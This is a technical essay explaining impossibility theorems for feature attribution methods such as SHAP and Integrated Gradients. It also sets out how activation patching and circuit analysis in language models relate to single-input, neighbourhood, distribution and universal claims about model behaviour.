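# Explaining one prediction and predicting a model's behaviour: what the impossibility theorems rule out, and whether mechanistic interpretability escapes them

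## What an explanation of one prediction says, and what a claim about the model says

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained machine learning models arrive at their outputs. Much of it works on one prediction at a time. For example, when a bank's model scores a loan applicant as a bad risk, an attribution method gives each item on the form a number for its contribution to that score. Researchers also trace which parts of a language model's network contributed to its completion of a particular sentence. Studying a network's internals in this way is called mechanistic interpretability.

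People often use an explanation of one prediction to learn what the model would do if the input were different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) point out in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that users turn to attributions to find out whether a better credit score would change an applicant's predicted chance of default, or whether a model that reads X-rays depends on a watermark. Theorems published since 2022 show that popular methods can leave users no better able to answer such questions than if they had guessed.

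### Four kinds of claim

A trained model is a function. Once training has fixed its internal numbers, called weights, the same input always gives the same output. We write the function as $f$ and an input as a list of features, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_p)$. For the bank, the features include income and credit score, and $f(x)$ is the predicted probability of default. For an image classifier, the features are pixels.

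Now take the sentence "the model relies on credit score". It can mean at least four things, and different evidence bears on each.

A *single-input claim* is a statement about how the model produced its output on one given input, such as "this applicant's risk came out high mainly because of her credit score." We can tell whether the claim is true from a full record of the computation on her application, once we have chosen a baseline against which to measure "because of."

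An explanation of one prediction may be a *neighbourhood claim*, which is a claim about the model's outputs on inputs close to a given one. For example, it may say that twenty more points of credit score would lower this applicant's predicted risk. We can determine whether the claim is true by running the model on enough nearby inputs, provided we know a limit on how steeply the output can change between them.

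A *distribution claim* describes the model's behaviour over a specified population, either on average or at a stated rate. An example is the claim that a higher credit score lowers the predicted risk for 95% of last year's applicants. We can determine whether this is true, up to sampling error, by running the model on a random sample of those applicants.

A *universal claim* covers every input in a specified set, such as the claim that a higher credit score would not raise the predicted risk for any possible applicant. One counterexample refutes a universal claim, but establishing it requires checking every input in the set or proving it from the model's weights.

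A universal claim implies the neighbourhood claims inside its set and a rate of 100% for any population drawn from that set. Neither a neighbourhood claim nor a rate implies the universal claim. A rate of 95% does not identify the applicants in the other 5%, and a neighbourhood claim that holds for one applicant may fail for the next.

Single-input claims differ somewhat from the other three kinds because they concern how the model produced an output, rather than what its outputs are. Two models can give the same output on every input and still compute it by different steps. Someone who only wants to know the outputs can often just run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated runs are enough to detect whether a feature matters near a given input, if there is a known limit on how steeply the output changes, although the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number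 of features that change together. Repeated runs are therefore a reliable alternative to an explanation offered in support of a neighbourhood claim.

### Gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP

*Feature attribution* methods give each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. The simplest candidate is the *gradient*, the list of slopes of the output as each feature moves by a tiny amount while the others stay put:

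$$\nabla f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}(x), \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}(x)\right)$$

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, object to using the gradient as an explanation, with the example of a one-feature network, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays constant. At $x=2$ the gradient is therefore 0, even though the output is 1 and the only feature must have produced it.

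Their remedy is a *baseline*, a reference input against which the method compares the input being explained. They argue that people who blame an outcome on some cause already compare it, implicitly, with what would have happened in the absence of that cause. The baseline stands in for the absence. For images it might be an all-black picture. *Integrated Gradients* then averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, and multiplies by the distance that the feature has travelled:

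$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the one-feature network, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The feature's attribution is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, the whole output.

*SHAP*, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows its formula from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Start with every feature at its baseline value and switch features, one after another, to their values in the input. Each switch changes the output by some amount. The amount depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders:

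$$\mathrm{SHAP}_j(x) = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\Big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\Big]$$

The sum is over all sets $S$ of features that exclude $j$. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$, and $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ have their values from the input and the rest come from the baseline. For SHAP, the baseline is usually a whole distribution, such as the training data. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the missing features drawn from their distribution conditional on the known ones. Common software ignores that dependence for convenience, and Bilodeau and colleagues analyse the software's version. If the baseline is a single input, the method reduces to baseline Shapley, as Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call it in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*.

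Under mild conditions on $f$, the numbers from either method sum to the model's output at the input minus its average output on the baseline. A method is *complete* if it has this property, which the gradient lacks.

### A product of two numbers

Let the model be $f(a,b) = ab$, let the input be $(2,3)$, and let the baseline be $(0,0)$. The output to explain is 6.

The slope in $a$ is $b$, and the slope in $b$ is $a$, so the gradient is $(3,2)$. Integrated Gradients follows the line $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. Along this line the slope in $a$ is $3\alpha$, which averages 1.5, and $a$ changes by 2, so $a$ gets $1.5 \times 2 = 3$. The slope in $b$ is $2\alpha$, which averages 1, and $b$ changes by 3, so $b$ also gets 3. SHAP averages over the two orders in which the inputs can switch. If $a$ switches first, the output goes from $0 \times 0$ to $2 \times 0$ and stays at 0. If $a$ switches second, the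 output goes from $0 \times 3$ to $2 \times 3$ and rises by 6. The average is 3, and $b$ gets 3 by the same reasoning, so both methods divide the 6 equally.

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, prove that the two methods agree on any plain product of features, whatever the baseline. The methods disagree on $ab^2$ and on the minimum of two numbers, an example from Sundararajan and colleagues. The table compares these cases, using a single baseline input throughout.

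| Model | Input | Baseline | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $ab$ | (2, 3) | (0, 0) | (3, 2) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| $ab$ | (2, 3) | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
| $ab^2$ | (2, 3) | (0, 0) | (9, 12) | (6, 12) | (9, 9) |
| $\min(a,b)$ | (1, 3) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |

So even a claim about a single input must state its baseline and its rule for sharing credit. "Each factor contributed 3" is true of $ab$ at $(2,3)$ relative to $(0,0)$ under these two rules. A different baseline gives different numbers that are equally correct. For the minimum, Sundararajan and colleagues themselves say that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

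In that sense, (3, 3) accounts for the output, but it leaves out how the effect of $a$ depends on $b$. When $b$ is −1, the model computes $-a$, so raising $a$ from 2 to 3 lowers the output from −2 to −3. The model $1.5a + b$ also outputs 6 at $(2,3)$ and 0 at the baseline, and both methods again give 3 and 3, but in this model raising $a$ raises the output whatever $b$ is. Someone who sees only the attributions cannot tell which of the two models produced them.

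In this example, the positive number for $a$ did point the right way close to the input, and $(2,-1)$ is a long way from $(2,3)$. But an attribution can mislead even close to the input. In the one-feature network, Integrated Gradients gives the feature 1 at $x=2$, yet changing the feature has no effect on the output so long as the feature stays above 1. Sundararajan and colleagues count the zero gradient as a failure, but it correctly describes what happens near $x=2$. It is wrong only as an answer to how much of the output is due to the feature.

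The words "local" and "global" tend to obscure this difference. Lundberg and Lee introduce local methods as those that explain a prediction from a single input, which is a claim about that input alone. Two sentences later they describe the same methods as trying to match the model on nearby inputs, which is a claim about a neighbourhood. Feng and colleagues class both SHAP and Integrated Gradients as local. Bilodeau and colleagues use "local" only for methods such as the gradient, which depend only on a small region around the input, and put SHAP and Integrated Gradients in a separate category because their baselines may be far from the input. "Global" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to a population or to every possible input.

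The best-known impossibility theorem, the one in Bilodeau and colleagues' paper, applies even near the input that the attribution explains. It concerns the model's outputs within a chosen radius of that input as one feature moves, and it holds however small the radius. The theorem is therefore stronger than a warning against extrapolating from the local to the global.

### Inside a language model

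These attribution methods need only a model's inputs, outputs and sometimes its gradients. Mechanistic interpretability involves intervening on the computation between input and output, mostly in language models.

A language model takes a text, the *prompt*, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). It outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. An *activation* is a value that the network computes between the prompt and the logits. Unlike the network's weights, activations change from prompt to prompt.

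Nearly all of this research concerns transformers, the dominant architecture for language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, for each token position, and each of its layers reads from the stream and adds to it. Part of what a layer adds comes from *attention heads*. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a head as reading the streams at the current and earlier positions, weighting those positions, gathering information from them according to the weights, and writing the result to the stream at the current position. Heads therefore carry information from one word to another. The rest of what a layer adds comes from blocks called MLPs, which work on each position separately. A *component* is a head, an MLP or any other part that an experimenter can single out. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model often used in such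 experiments, has twelve layers with twelve heads each.

*Activation patching* replaces an activation with its value from a run on another input and measures how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs:

1. The clean run. The model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves its activations.
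2. The corrupted run. The model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the experimenter records the output, which now favours "Rome".
3. The patched run. The model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but with one component's activation overwritten by the value saved in the clean run.

If "Paris" comes back in the patched run, the component matters for producing that answer. To put a number on it, take the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" in each run, call this difference $D$, and compute

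$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. The experimenter repeats the patched run for each component of interest, such as every head.

Patching also works in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Restoring a component in the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, while corrupting it in the clean run tests whether it is necessary, and neither result implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a component C that fires only if both A and B do. Restoring A in the corrupted run doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A in the clean run breaks it.

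The result of patching also depends heavily on the second prompt, much as an attribution depends on its baseline. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that process the landmark, whereas patching between the English sentence and an Italian version of it locates the parts that respond to the language. A component that both prompts use in the same way will not show up.

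*Ablation* instead removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero, to an average, or to a value from another input. Setting it to zero is crude, and Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network depend on the component's usual average output. They replaced each output with its mean over a set of similar sentences, which removes what varies among those sentences and keeps what they have in common.

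Their paper also gives the standard example of a *circuit*, a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces most of the network's performance on a given task. If the model is drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, a circuit is a part of that graph. Researchers run a circuit by ablating everything else in the model. The circuit's *faithfulness* is how closely its output then matches the full model's.

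The task was to supply the next name in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, which the researchers generated from 15 templates. They worked backwards from the output, looking at each step for the heads that fed the ones already found, and identified 26 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how later work automated the search. One method, ACDC, goes through the model's computational graph and deletes the edges whose removal changes the output least, leaving a sparse subgraph.

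The four kinds of claim apply here as they did to attributions. "Restoring one head brings back 'Paris' on the Colosseum prompt" is a single-input claim, and the patched run supports it directly. The 99.3% is a distribution claim about sentences from 15 templates, as is any faithfulness score averaged over those sentences. "These heads are how GPT-2 small works out who received the drink" sounds like a claim about every sentence of that kind, including those that no template generates. Heimersheim and Nanda state explicitly that patching supports no conclusion about behaviour outside the prompts used, and later experiments have tested this by evaluating circuits on other prompts.

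Still, in an intervention, researchers change the computation itself and observe the result, which they don't do in an attribution, so it is reasonable to hope that the findings will carry over to new inputs. Whether they do depends on what the experiment holds fixed and what it lets vary. For interventions, as for attributions, circuits and plain runs of the model, we have to ask which of the four claims the evidence supports.

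## The theorem that attributions can be no better than guessing

Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of Sundararajan and colleagues' one-feature network to its feature, even at inputs where small changes to the feature have no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such cases are unavoidable for a broad class of attribution methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A user who infers from one of these attributions that the output rises with the feature near the input could be wrong, because another model with exactly the same attribution has an output that falls there. Bilodeau and colleagues first posted the theorem in December 2022 and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024.

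### Scoring a user's conclusions

Bilodeau and colleagues use a hypothesis test to compare the conclusions people draw from attributions with guessing. The user has a question with two possible answers, for example whether the output rises or falls as one feature goes up near a given input. One answer, say "it rises", is the null hypothesis, and the other is the alternative. Let $F_0$ be the set of models for which the null hypothesis is true, and $F_1$ the set for which the alternative is true. The user knows the input $x$, the baseline and the attribution method, but doesn't know which model from these two sets is the real one.

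A test $h$ is a rule that turns the attributions $\Phi(f)$ into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. "Reject if the feature's attribution is negative" is a test, and so is "toss a coin", which ignores the attributions altogether. Two numbers score the test:

$$\text{Specificity} = \inf_{f \in F_0}\big[1 - h(\Phi(f))\big], \qquad \text{Sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in F_1} h(\Phi(f))$$

Here "inf" means the lowest value over the set. Specificity is therefore the rate at which the user correctly keeps a true null hypothesis, on the model where that rate is lowest. Sensitivity is the rate at which the user correctly rejects a false one, on the model where that rate is lowest. A perfect test scores 1 on both.

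In medicine, these two terms describe averages over patients, but here they describe the worst case over models, because the user has only one model and wants a conclusion that holds whichever model it is. Much of the argument about the theorem's importance is about this choice of the worst case over the average.

A coin that rejects with probability $q$ has specificity $1-q$ and sensitivity $q$. Someone who always rejects has sensitivity 1 and specificity 0. For every such guess the two numbers add up to 1, so a test beats guessing only if they add up to more. The main result, Theorem 3.3, is that for every test based on a complete and linear attribution method,

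$$\text{Specificity} \le 1 - \text{Sensitivity}$$

### Completeness and linearity

Write $\Phi_j(f)$ for the attribution of feature $j$, and $X$ for a random draw from the baseline distribution. In this notation, completeness is the condition

$$\sum_{j=1}^{p} \Phi_j(f) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

A method is *linear* if, when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone:

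$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{p} f_j(x_j) \quad \Rightarrow \quad \Phi_j(f) = \Phi(f_j)$$

For instance, in $f(a,b) = 3a + b^2$, a linear method must give $a$ the same attribution as in the model $3a$. The condition does not constrain models such as $ab$, in which the features interact.

Together, the two properties fix every attribution in a sum of one-feature functions. Each $f_j$ has only one feature, and by completeness that feature must receive the entire difference, so

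$$\Phi_j(f) = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

SHAP and Integrated Gradients give different attributions for $ab^2$ and for the minimum of two numbers, but they must give the same ones for models of this simple form, which are the only models the proof needs. The theorem therefore applies to any complete and linear method, including future ones, however it shares out credit for interactions.

### Three models with one feature

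Let the input be 0, the baseline −1 and the radius 0.4. The user's question is about the output when the feature lies between −0.4 and 0.4. Consider three models:

- Model A is $f(t) = t$.
- Model B is $-t$ from −0.5 upward. Below −0.5 it follows a straight line through $(-1,-1)$ and $(-0.5, 0.5)$.
- Model C is the same as A from −0.5 upward. Below −0.5 it follows a straight line that reaches 4 at −1.

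With a single feature, completeness alone determines the attribution, which is $f(0) - f(-1)$.

| Model | Output at −1 | Output at 0 | Attribution | Output at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 1 | −0.4 |
| C | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0.4 |

A and B both have an attribution of 1, which is correct as a single-input claim because each model's output is 1 higher at 0 than at the baseline. But raising the feature from 0 raises A's output and lowers B's, so the neighbourhood claim doesn't follow from the attribution.

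Any rule that uses only the attribution must treat A and B alike, because the attribution is 1 for both. If the rule gives the answer "rises", the user is wrong about B, and if it gives "falls", the user is wrong about A. If the user instead answers at random, choosing "falls" with probability $q$, they are right about A with probability $1-q$ and right about B with probability $q$, the same as guessing without the attribution. Seeing the model's output as well wouldn't help, since A and B have the same output at the input and at the baseline.

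Conversely, models A and C are identical throughout the interval the user cares about, but their attributions have opposite signs. The obvious rule, which takes a positive attribution as a sign that the output rises, therefore does worse than a coin flip by this measure. It is wrong about C, which rises, so its specificity is 0, and it is wrong about B, which falls, so its sensitivity is also 0.

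### From the example to the theorem

The example depends on two facts, and the theorem's two assumptions are general versions of them.

The first fact is that the baseline lies outside the interval in question. In general, Assumption 1 requires the baseline distribution to place some probability outside the neighbourhood. This usually holds. When SHAP compares an applicant with the whole training set, for example, most of the other applicants' credit scores differ from hers by more than a few points.

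The second is that B and C can bend. Assumption 2 requires the class of possible models to be rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, which consist of straight segments joined end to end. Neural networks easily satisfy it if they use ReLU units, which compute $\max(0, z)$. A single bend takes a single unit:

$$B(t) = -t - 4\max(0, -0.5 - t), \qquad C(t) = t + 10\max(0, -0.5 - t)$$

Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove Theorem 3.4, from which the main result follows. For any model behaviour within the radius as feature $j$ moves, and any number as the attribution of feature $j$, the class contains a model with both.

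The construction works as follows for a model that depends only on feature $j$. Let $g$ be the chosen behaviour and $\varphi$ the chosen attribution. Take a function $u$ that is zero within the radius and positive outside it, such as $u(t) = \max(0, |t - x_j| - \delta)$, where $\delta$ is the radius. Adding a multiple of $u$ to $g$ changes nothing inside the neighbourhood, but it does change the average output on the baseline. By the formula for one-feature functions,

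$$\Phi_j(g + cu) = g(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[g(X_j)] - c\,\mathbb{E}[u(X_j)]$$

Assumption 1 ensures that $\mathbb{E}[u(X_j)] > 0$, so for any number $\varphi$ we can solve for the $c$ that makes the right-hand side equal to $\varphi$.

The desired behaviour for model B is $-t$, which by itself would get an attribution of −1. The attribution has to be 1 instead, so the term with the coefficient −4 lowers the output at the baseline by 2.

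The attributions of other features don't help the user either. Any complete and linear method gives zero to a feature that the model ignores. If the model adds separate functions of the other features, those functions don't affect the attribution of feature $j$, because the method is linear. So we can build two models, one from $F_0$ and one from $F_1$, that have identical attributions for every feature.

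Theorem 3.3 uses the fact that a test rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability, $q$, for both of these models. The null hypothesis is true for the first model, and the user keeps it with probability $1-q$, so the test's specificity is at most $1-q$. It is false for the second model, so the test's sensitivity is at most $q$. Their sum is therefore at most 1.

The formula also shows that the less of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood, the more extreme a misleading model has to be. If 90% of the baseline in the example moves to −0.3, inside the radius, and 10% stays at −1, model A's attribution becomes 0.37. A model that falls near 0 like B can still match this, but its output at −1 now has to be −6.4 instead of −1. If the whole baseline moves to −0.3, no such model can match A in this example. A's attribution is then 0.3 and B's is −0.3, and both signs are right.

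Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, had already proposed a version of SHAP that gives more weight to baseline examples near the input. They describe an input where the model's output is above the population average but below the output at every nearby input. Ordinary SHAP gives a positive attribution there, while their version gives a negative one. This may well suit a user who wants to know about the neighbourhood. However, the weights in their standard scheme shrink with distance but never reach zero, so baseline examples outside any given radius can still have some weight. The attributions also shrink towards zero as the neighbourhood narrows.

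### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two tasks for which people commonly use attributions.

One task is recourse, which means finding a change a person could make to get a better decision, such as raising her credit score. This requires knowing whether the output increases or decreases with a feature near the input, so the example of models A and B applies. No test based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee better accuracy than guessing. If a person raised the feature because B's attribution was positive, B's output would fall.

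The other task is to detect spurious features, as when a developer checks whether an X-ray model relies on a watermark. Here the null hypothesis is that the output stays constant as the feature changes within the radius, and the alternative is that the output changes by at least some set amount. It is tempting to conclude from an attribution near zero that the model ignores the feature. Two more models with the same input and baseline show why this fails:

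- Model D is 0 from −0.5 upward and falls in a straight line to −1 at −1. Its attribution is 1, yet small changes to the feature have no effect.
- Model E equals $t$ from −0.5 upward and returns in a straight line to 0 at −1. Its attribution is 0, yet the output moves one for one with the feature near the input.

E is the more worrying of the two for a safety check, because the developer would clear a feature the model depends on. The feature's effects between the baseline and the input cancel out. As the feature increases from −1, the output falls by 0.5 and then rises by 0.5.

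A stricter threshold wouldn't solve the problem. If a developer cleared a feature only when its attribution was exactly zero, E would still pass. Flagging only features with very large attributions wouldn't help either, because we can lower D's value at the baseline as far as we like while keeping D flat around the input.

### What the gradient can do

The gradient at 0 is 1 for model A, −1 for B and 1 for C. It gives the right direction in all three cases because it depends only on the model's behaviour immediately around the input.

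Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a test based on the gradient succeeds when the question is local enough (Proposition 3.5), but that complete and linear methods remain no better than guessing on such questions, however small the radius (Proposition 3.6). A smaller radius doesn't help these methods because the proof only requires some of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood, and a smaller neighbourhood leaves more of the baseline outside.

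This changes how we should read Sundararajan and colleagues' case against the gradient. If a method's attributions must add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at a baseline, they have to depend on both outputs, and the baseline usually lies far from the input. This requirement makes the attributions an unreliable guide to how the model behaves near the input.

For a smooth model with a nonzero slope, the gradient gives the right direction for small enough changes, but how small depends on the model. Suppose the output rises with slope 1 from 0 to 0.1 and then falls with slope −1. At 0 the gradient is 1, yet moving the feature up by 0.4 lowers the output to −0.2. The peak could just as easily be at 0.001, so for a radius fixed in advance, the gradient doesn't guarantee the right direction for all models either. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for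 Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) uses a different definition of information and reaches the compatible conclusion that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but become informative if its slopes and curvature are known to be low.

### Whether the bad cases are rare

We can prove the theorem for a given question with just two models of our choosing. A practitioner could reasonably object that trained models aren't chosen to defeat attribution methods. If training hardly ever produces networks like B and C, attributions might be right nearly all the time, and the theorem would have little practical importance.

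The theorem is compatible with that possibility. In their plain-language summary, Bilodeau and colleagues say that users cannot conclude that they are doing better than random guessing. A user whose attribution happens to be right cannot tell this from the attribution. To rely on it, the user needs to know something else about the model, for instance that its output rarely changes direction between the baseline and the input.

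A general preference for simple models isn't enough. It would favour A over B, since A has no bend. But another model has slope 2 from −0.5 upward and a constant output of −1 below that point. Like B, it has one bend and an attribution of 1, but its output rises at 0 while B's falls. Bilodeau and colleagues point out more generally that for every model a test gets right, there is an equally simple one it gets wrong.

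They also answer the objection with Proposition 3.10, a result about typical models. When models are drawn at random from a simple family and the baseline has mean zero, the attribution has the wrong sign in 25% to 50% of cases.

We can see how rates of this size arise by making the running example random. Keep the input at 0 and the bend at −0.5. Let the slope be $a$ above the bend and $b$ below it, and draw both independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. With the baseline at −1, the attribution is

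$$f(0) - f(-1) = 0.5a + 0.5b$$

The output near 0 rises if $a$ is positive and falls if $a$ is negative. The attribution has the wrong sign when $b$ has the opposite sign to $a$ and a larger magnitude. Each of these two conditions holds in half of the models, so the sign is wrong in 25% of them. If we move the baseline to −2, the attribution becomes $0.5a + 1.5b$ and the error rate rises to about 40%. As the baseline moves further away, the rate approaches 50% because the slope near the input contributes less to the total. A baseline closer than −1 brings the rate below 25%.

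In random families, then, the attribution isn't always worthless. A sign that is right three times out of four beats a coin flip on average, though it may be wrong for any particular model. Its accuracy depends on how much of the distance between baseline and input has the same slope as the neighbourhood. We can't learn that proportion for trained networks from random families, so we need experiments. Bilodeau and colleagues ran some on real data, and the results were close to guessing.

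Misleading attributions also turn up without anyone constructing a model to produce them. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues use the following model to motivate their method:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} 2x_2^2 & \text{if } x_1 > 0 \\ -x_2^2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They keep $x_2$ at 2, draw the baseline from a standard normal distribution, and find that SHAP gives $x_1$ the same attribution at every positive value, which is 3.75 by the SHAP formula. At $x_1 = 0.01$, a tiny decrease in $x_1$ takes the output from 8 to −4. At $x_1 = 3$, moving $x_1$ by 0.4 in either direction has no effect. This example compares one model at two inputs, whereas the theorem compares two models at one input, but the user has the same difficulty in both cases. Here, the user cannot tell from an attribution of 3.75 whether a small change in $x_1$ would reverse the decision.

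### What the theorem does not cover

Methods that lack either of the two properties fall outside the theorem. The gradient isn't complete. SHAP as Lundberg and Lee originally defined it, which draws the missing features conditional on the known ones, is generally not linear when features are correlated. If income and credit score are correlated, this version can give income a nonzero attribution in a model that uses only the credit score, whereas linearity would require zero. The excluded methods may still be unreliable, and other impossibility results apply to some of them. The theorem also concerns features that vary continuously, so it doesn't cover a yes-or-no answer on a form, which can't change by a small amount.

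The result doesn't apply to linear models either, because Assumption 2 requires a richer class. If the model is $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_px_p + c$, the attribution of feature $j$ is

$$\Phi_j(f) = w_j\,(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$$

Anyone who knows the baseline can recover the slope $w_j$ by dividing the attribution by $x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j]$, provided that difference isn't zero. The slope is the same at every input, so in this case an explanation of one prediction supports a universal claim. Günther and colleagues list this among the existing guarantees for attribution methods, but object that such guarantees cover only models so simple that they need little explanation. The user also has to know beforehand that the model is linear, since the attributions for models A and B look the same.

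The theorem limits only users who have the attributions but can't run the model. Someone who can run it needs just one run to find out how twenty more points of credit score would change a borrower's predicted risk.

It takes more work to find out whether a feature has any effect within a whole neighbourhood, because the effect might lie between the points that we try. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore assume a known limit $L$ on how steeply the output can change. Under that limit an effect can't be an arbitrarily narrow spike, and random sampling has a fair chance of hitting it. Their test runs the model at $n$ random values of the feature within the radius and rejects "no effect" if the output changes. By Theorem 5.1, for an effect of size $\varepsilon$ and a radius $\delta$, this test achieves

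$$\text{Specificity} = 1, \qquad \text{Sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

Specificity is 1 because a feature with no effect never produces a change. The fraction is the chance that one query detects a real effect, and the bracket raised to the power $n$ is the chance that all $n$ queries miss it.

With $L = 1$, a radius of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, each query has a 0.4 chance of detecting the effect. Five queries give a sensitivity of $1 - 0.6^5$, or about 92%. The formula assumes that the effect doesn't peak at the edge of the interval. If it does, half of it falls outside and the chance per query drops to 0.2. Five queries then give a sensitivity of about 67%, and eleven are needed to get above 90%.

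Knowing the limit $L$ sometimes helps a person reading attributions, but not in general, so the comparison isn't unfair merely because the person running the model knows $L$ and the person reading attributions in the main theorem doesn't. If no slope exceeds 1, an attribution of 1 with the baseline at −1 means the model must rise steadily with slope 1 from the baseline to the input. But consider a model that always outputs 0, and another that outputs 0 up to the input and then rises with slope 1 until it levels off at 0.01. Neither is steeper than 1, and both get an attribution of 0 from the baseline at −1. A few queries just above the input would tell them apart.

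When three features can change together, the chance per query falls from 0.4 to $0.4^3$, and it takes 35 queries to reach 90% sensitivity. With ten features it falls to $0.4^{10}$, or about one in 9,500. Bilodeau and colleagues put the requirement for ten features at roughly 20,000 queries. By the formula, that gives about 88% sensitivity, and reaching 90% takes about 22,000. SHAP also runs the model many times. An exact calculation for ten features needs the average output for each of 1,024 sets of features, which takes more than 20,000 runs even with only twenty baseline examples. But for an image with thousands of pixels that may all change at once, no feasible number of random queries would find the effect, so a user would have to narrow the question to a few features first.

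## Other theorems, and the assumptions that make an explanation informative

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers neither the gradient nor explanations that don't give numbers to features. A *counterfactual explanation*, for instance, is a similar input that gets a different decision, such as the same loan application with 10,000 dollars more in the bank. An *anchor* is a rule that the applicant satisfies, such as "income below 30,000 dollars and no savings", together with its precision, the share of people satisfying the rule who get the same decision as the applicant.

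In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther and colleagues apply one definition of information to gradients, SHAP, counterfactuals and anchors. They prove that all four can be uninformative if the model could be arbitrarily complex, but become informative once the user knows that the model is simple enough.

### Which models an explanation rules out

A person who receives an explanation usually already knows something about the model, for example that it is a decision tree. Let $F$ be the set of all models that fit this knowledge. The prediction $f(x_0)$ rules out every model with a different output at $x_0$, which leaves a smaller set, $F_{\text{predict}}$. The explanation may rule out more, which leaves $F_{\text{explain}}$. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if $F_{\text{explain}}$ is less complex than $F_{\text{predict}}$.

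They measure complexity by how well a set of models can fit random labels. Draw $n$ inputs from the population and toss a coin for each, to label it $+1$ or $-1$. Then find the model in the set whose outputs agree best with the labels. The average agreement over many such draws is the *Rademacher complexity*:

$$R_n(F) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i f(x_i)\right]$$

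Here $\sigma_i$ is the label of input $x_i$, and "sup" means the highest value over the models in the set. If outputs range from −1 to 1, a set that can match every possible labelling scores 1. A set with one model scores 0, because its outputs match coin-toss labels as often as they differ from them.

An explanation can rule out some models and still be uninformative. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and gives a fixed output for each combination of results, called a leaf, so its gradient is 0 almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient at $x_0$ is 0 excludes only the trees that have a boundary exactly there. The gradient is uninformative because the remaining trees can fit random labels as well as the full set could.

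### Fitting any labels without changing the SHAP values

The negative result for SHAP is less obvious than the one for gradients, because SHAP depends on the model's outputs across the whole population. Günther and colleagues prove it for decision trees of unlimited depth. Suppose there are two features, income and credit score. The SHAP formula for income is then

$$\Phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{income}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{income, score}) - v(\text{score})\big]$$

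where $v$, as before, is the average output when the named features are fixed at the applicant's values and the others vary. The proof shows that a tree can keep these four values and still fit any labels:

1. Plot every possible applicant, with income on one axis and credit score on the other, and draw a vertical and a horizontal line through this applicant. Her SHAP values depend only on the outputs along this cross and on the overall average.
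2. Draw $n$ other applicants at random. If both features vary continuously, the chance that any of them has exactly her income or exactly her score is zero, so none of them lies on the cross.
3. Toss a coin for each of them, and put a box around each that is too small to touch the cross. Add leaves to the tree so that its output inside each box matches the coin.
4. The boxes may have shifted the overall average slightly. Change the output somewhere else off the cross to restore it.

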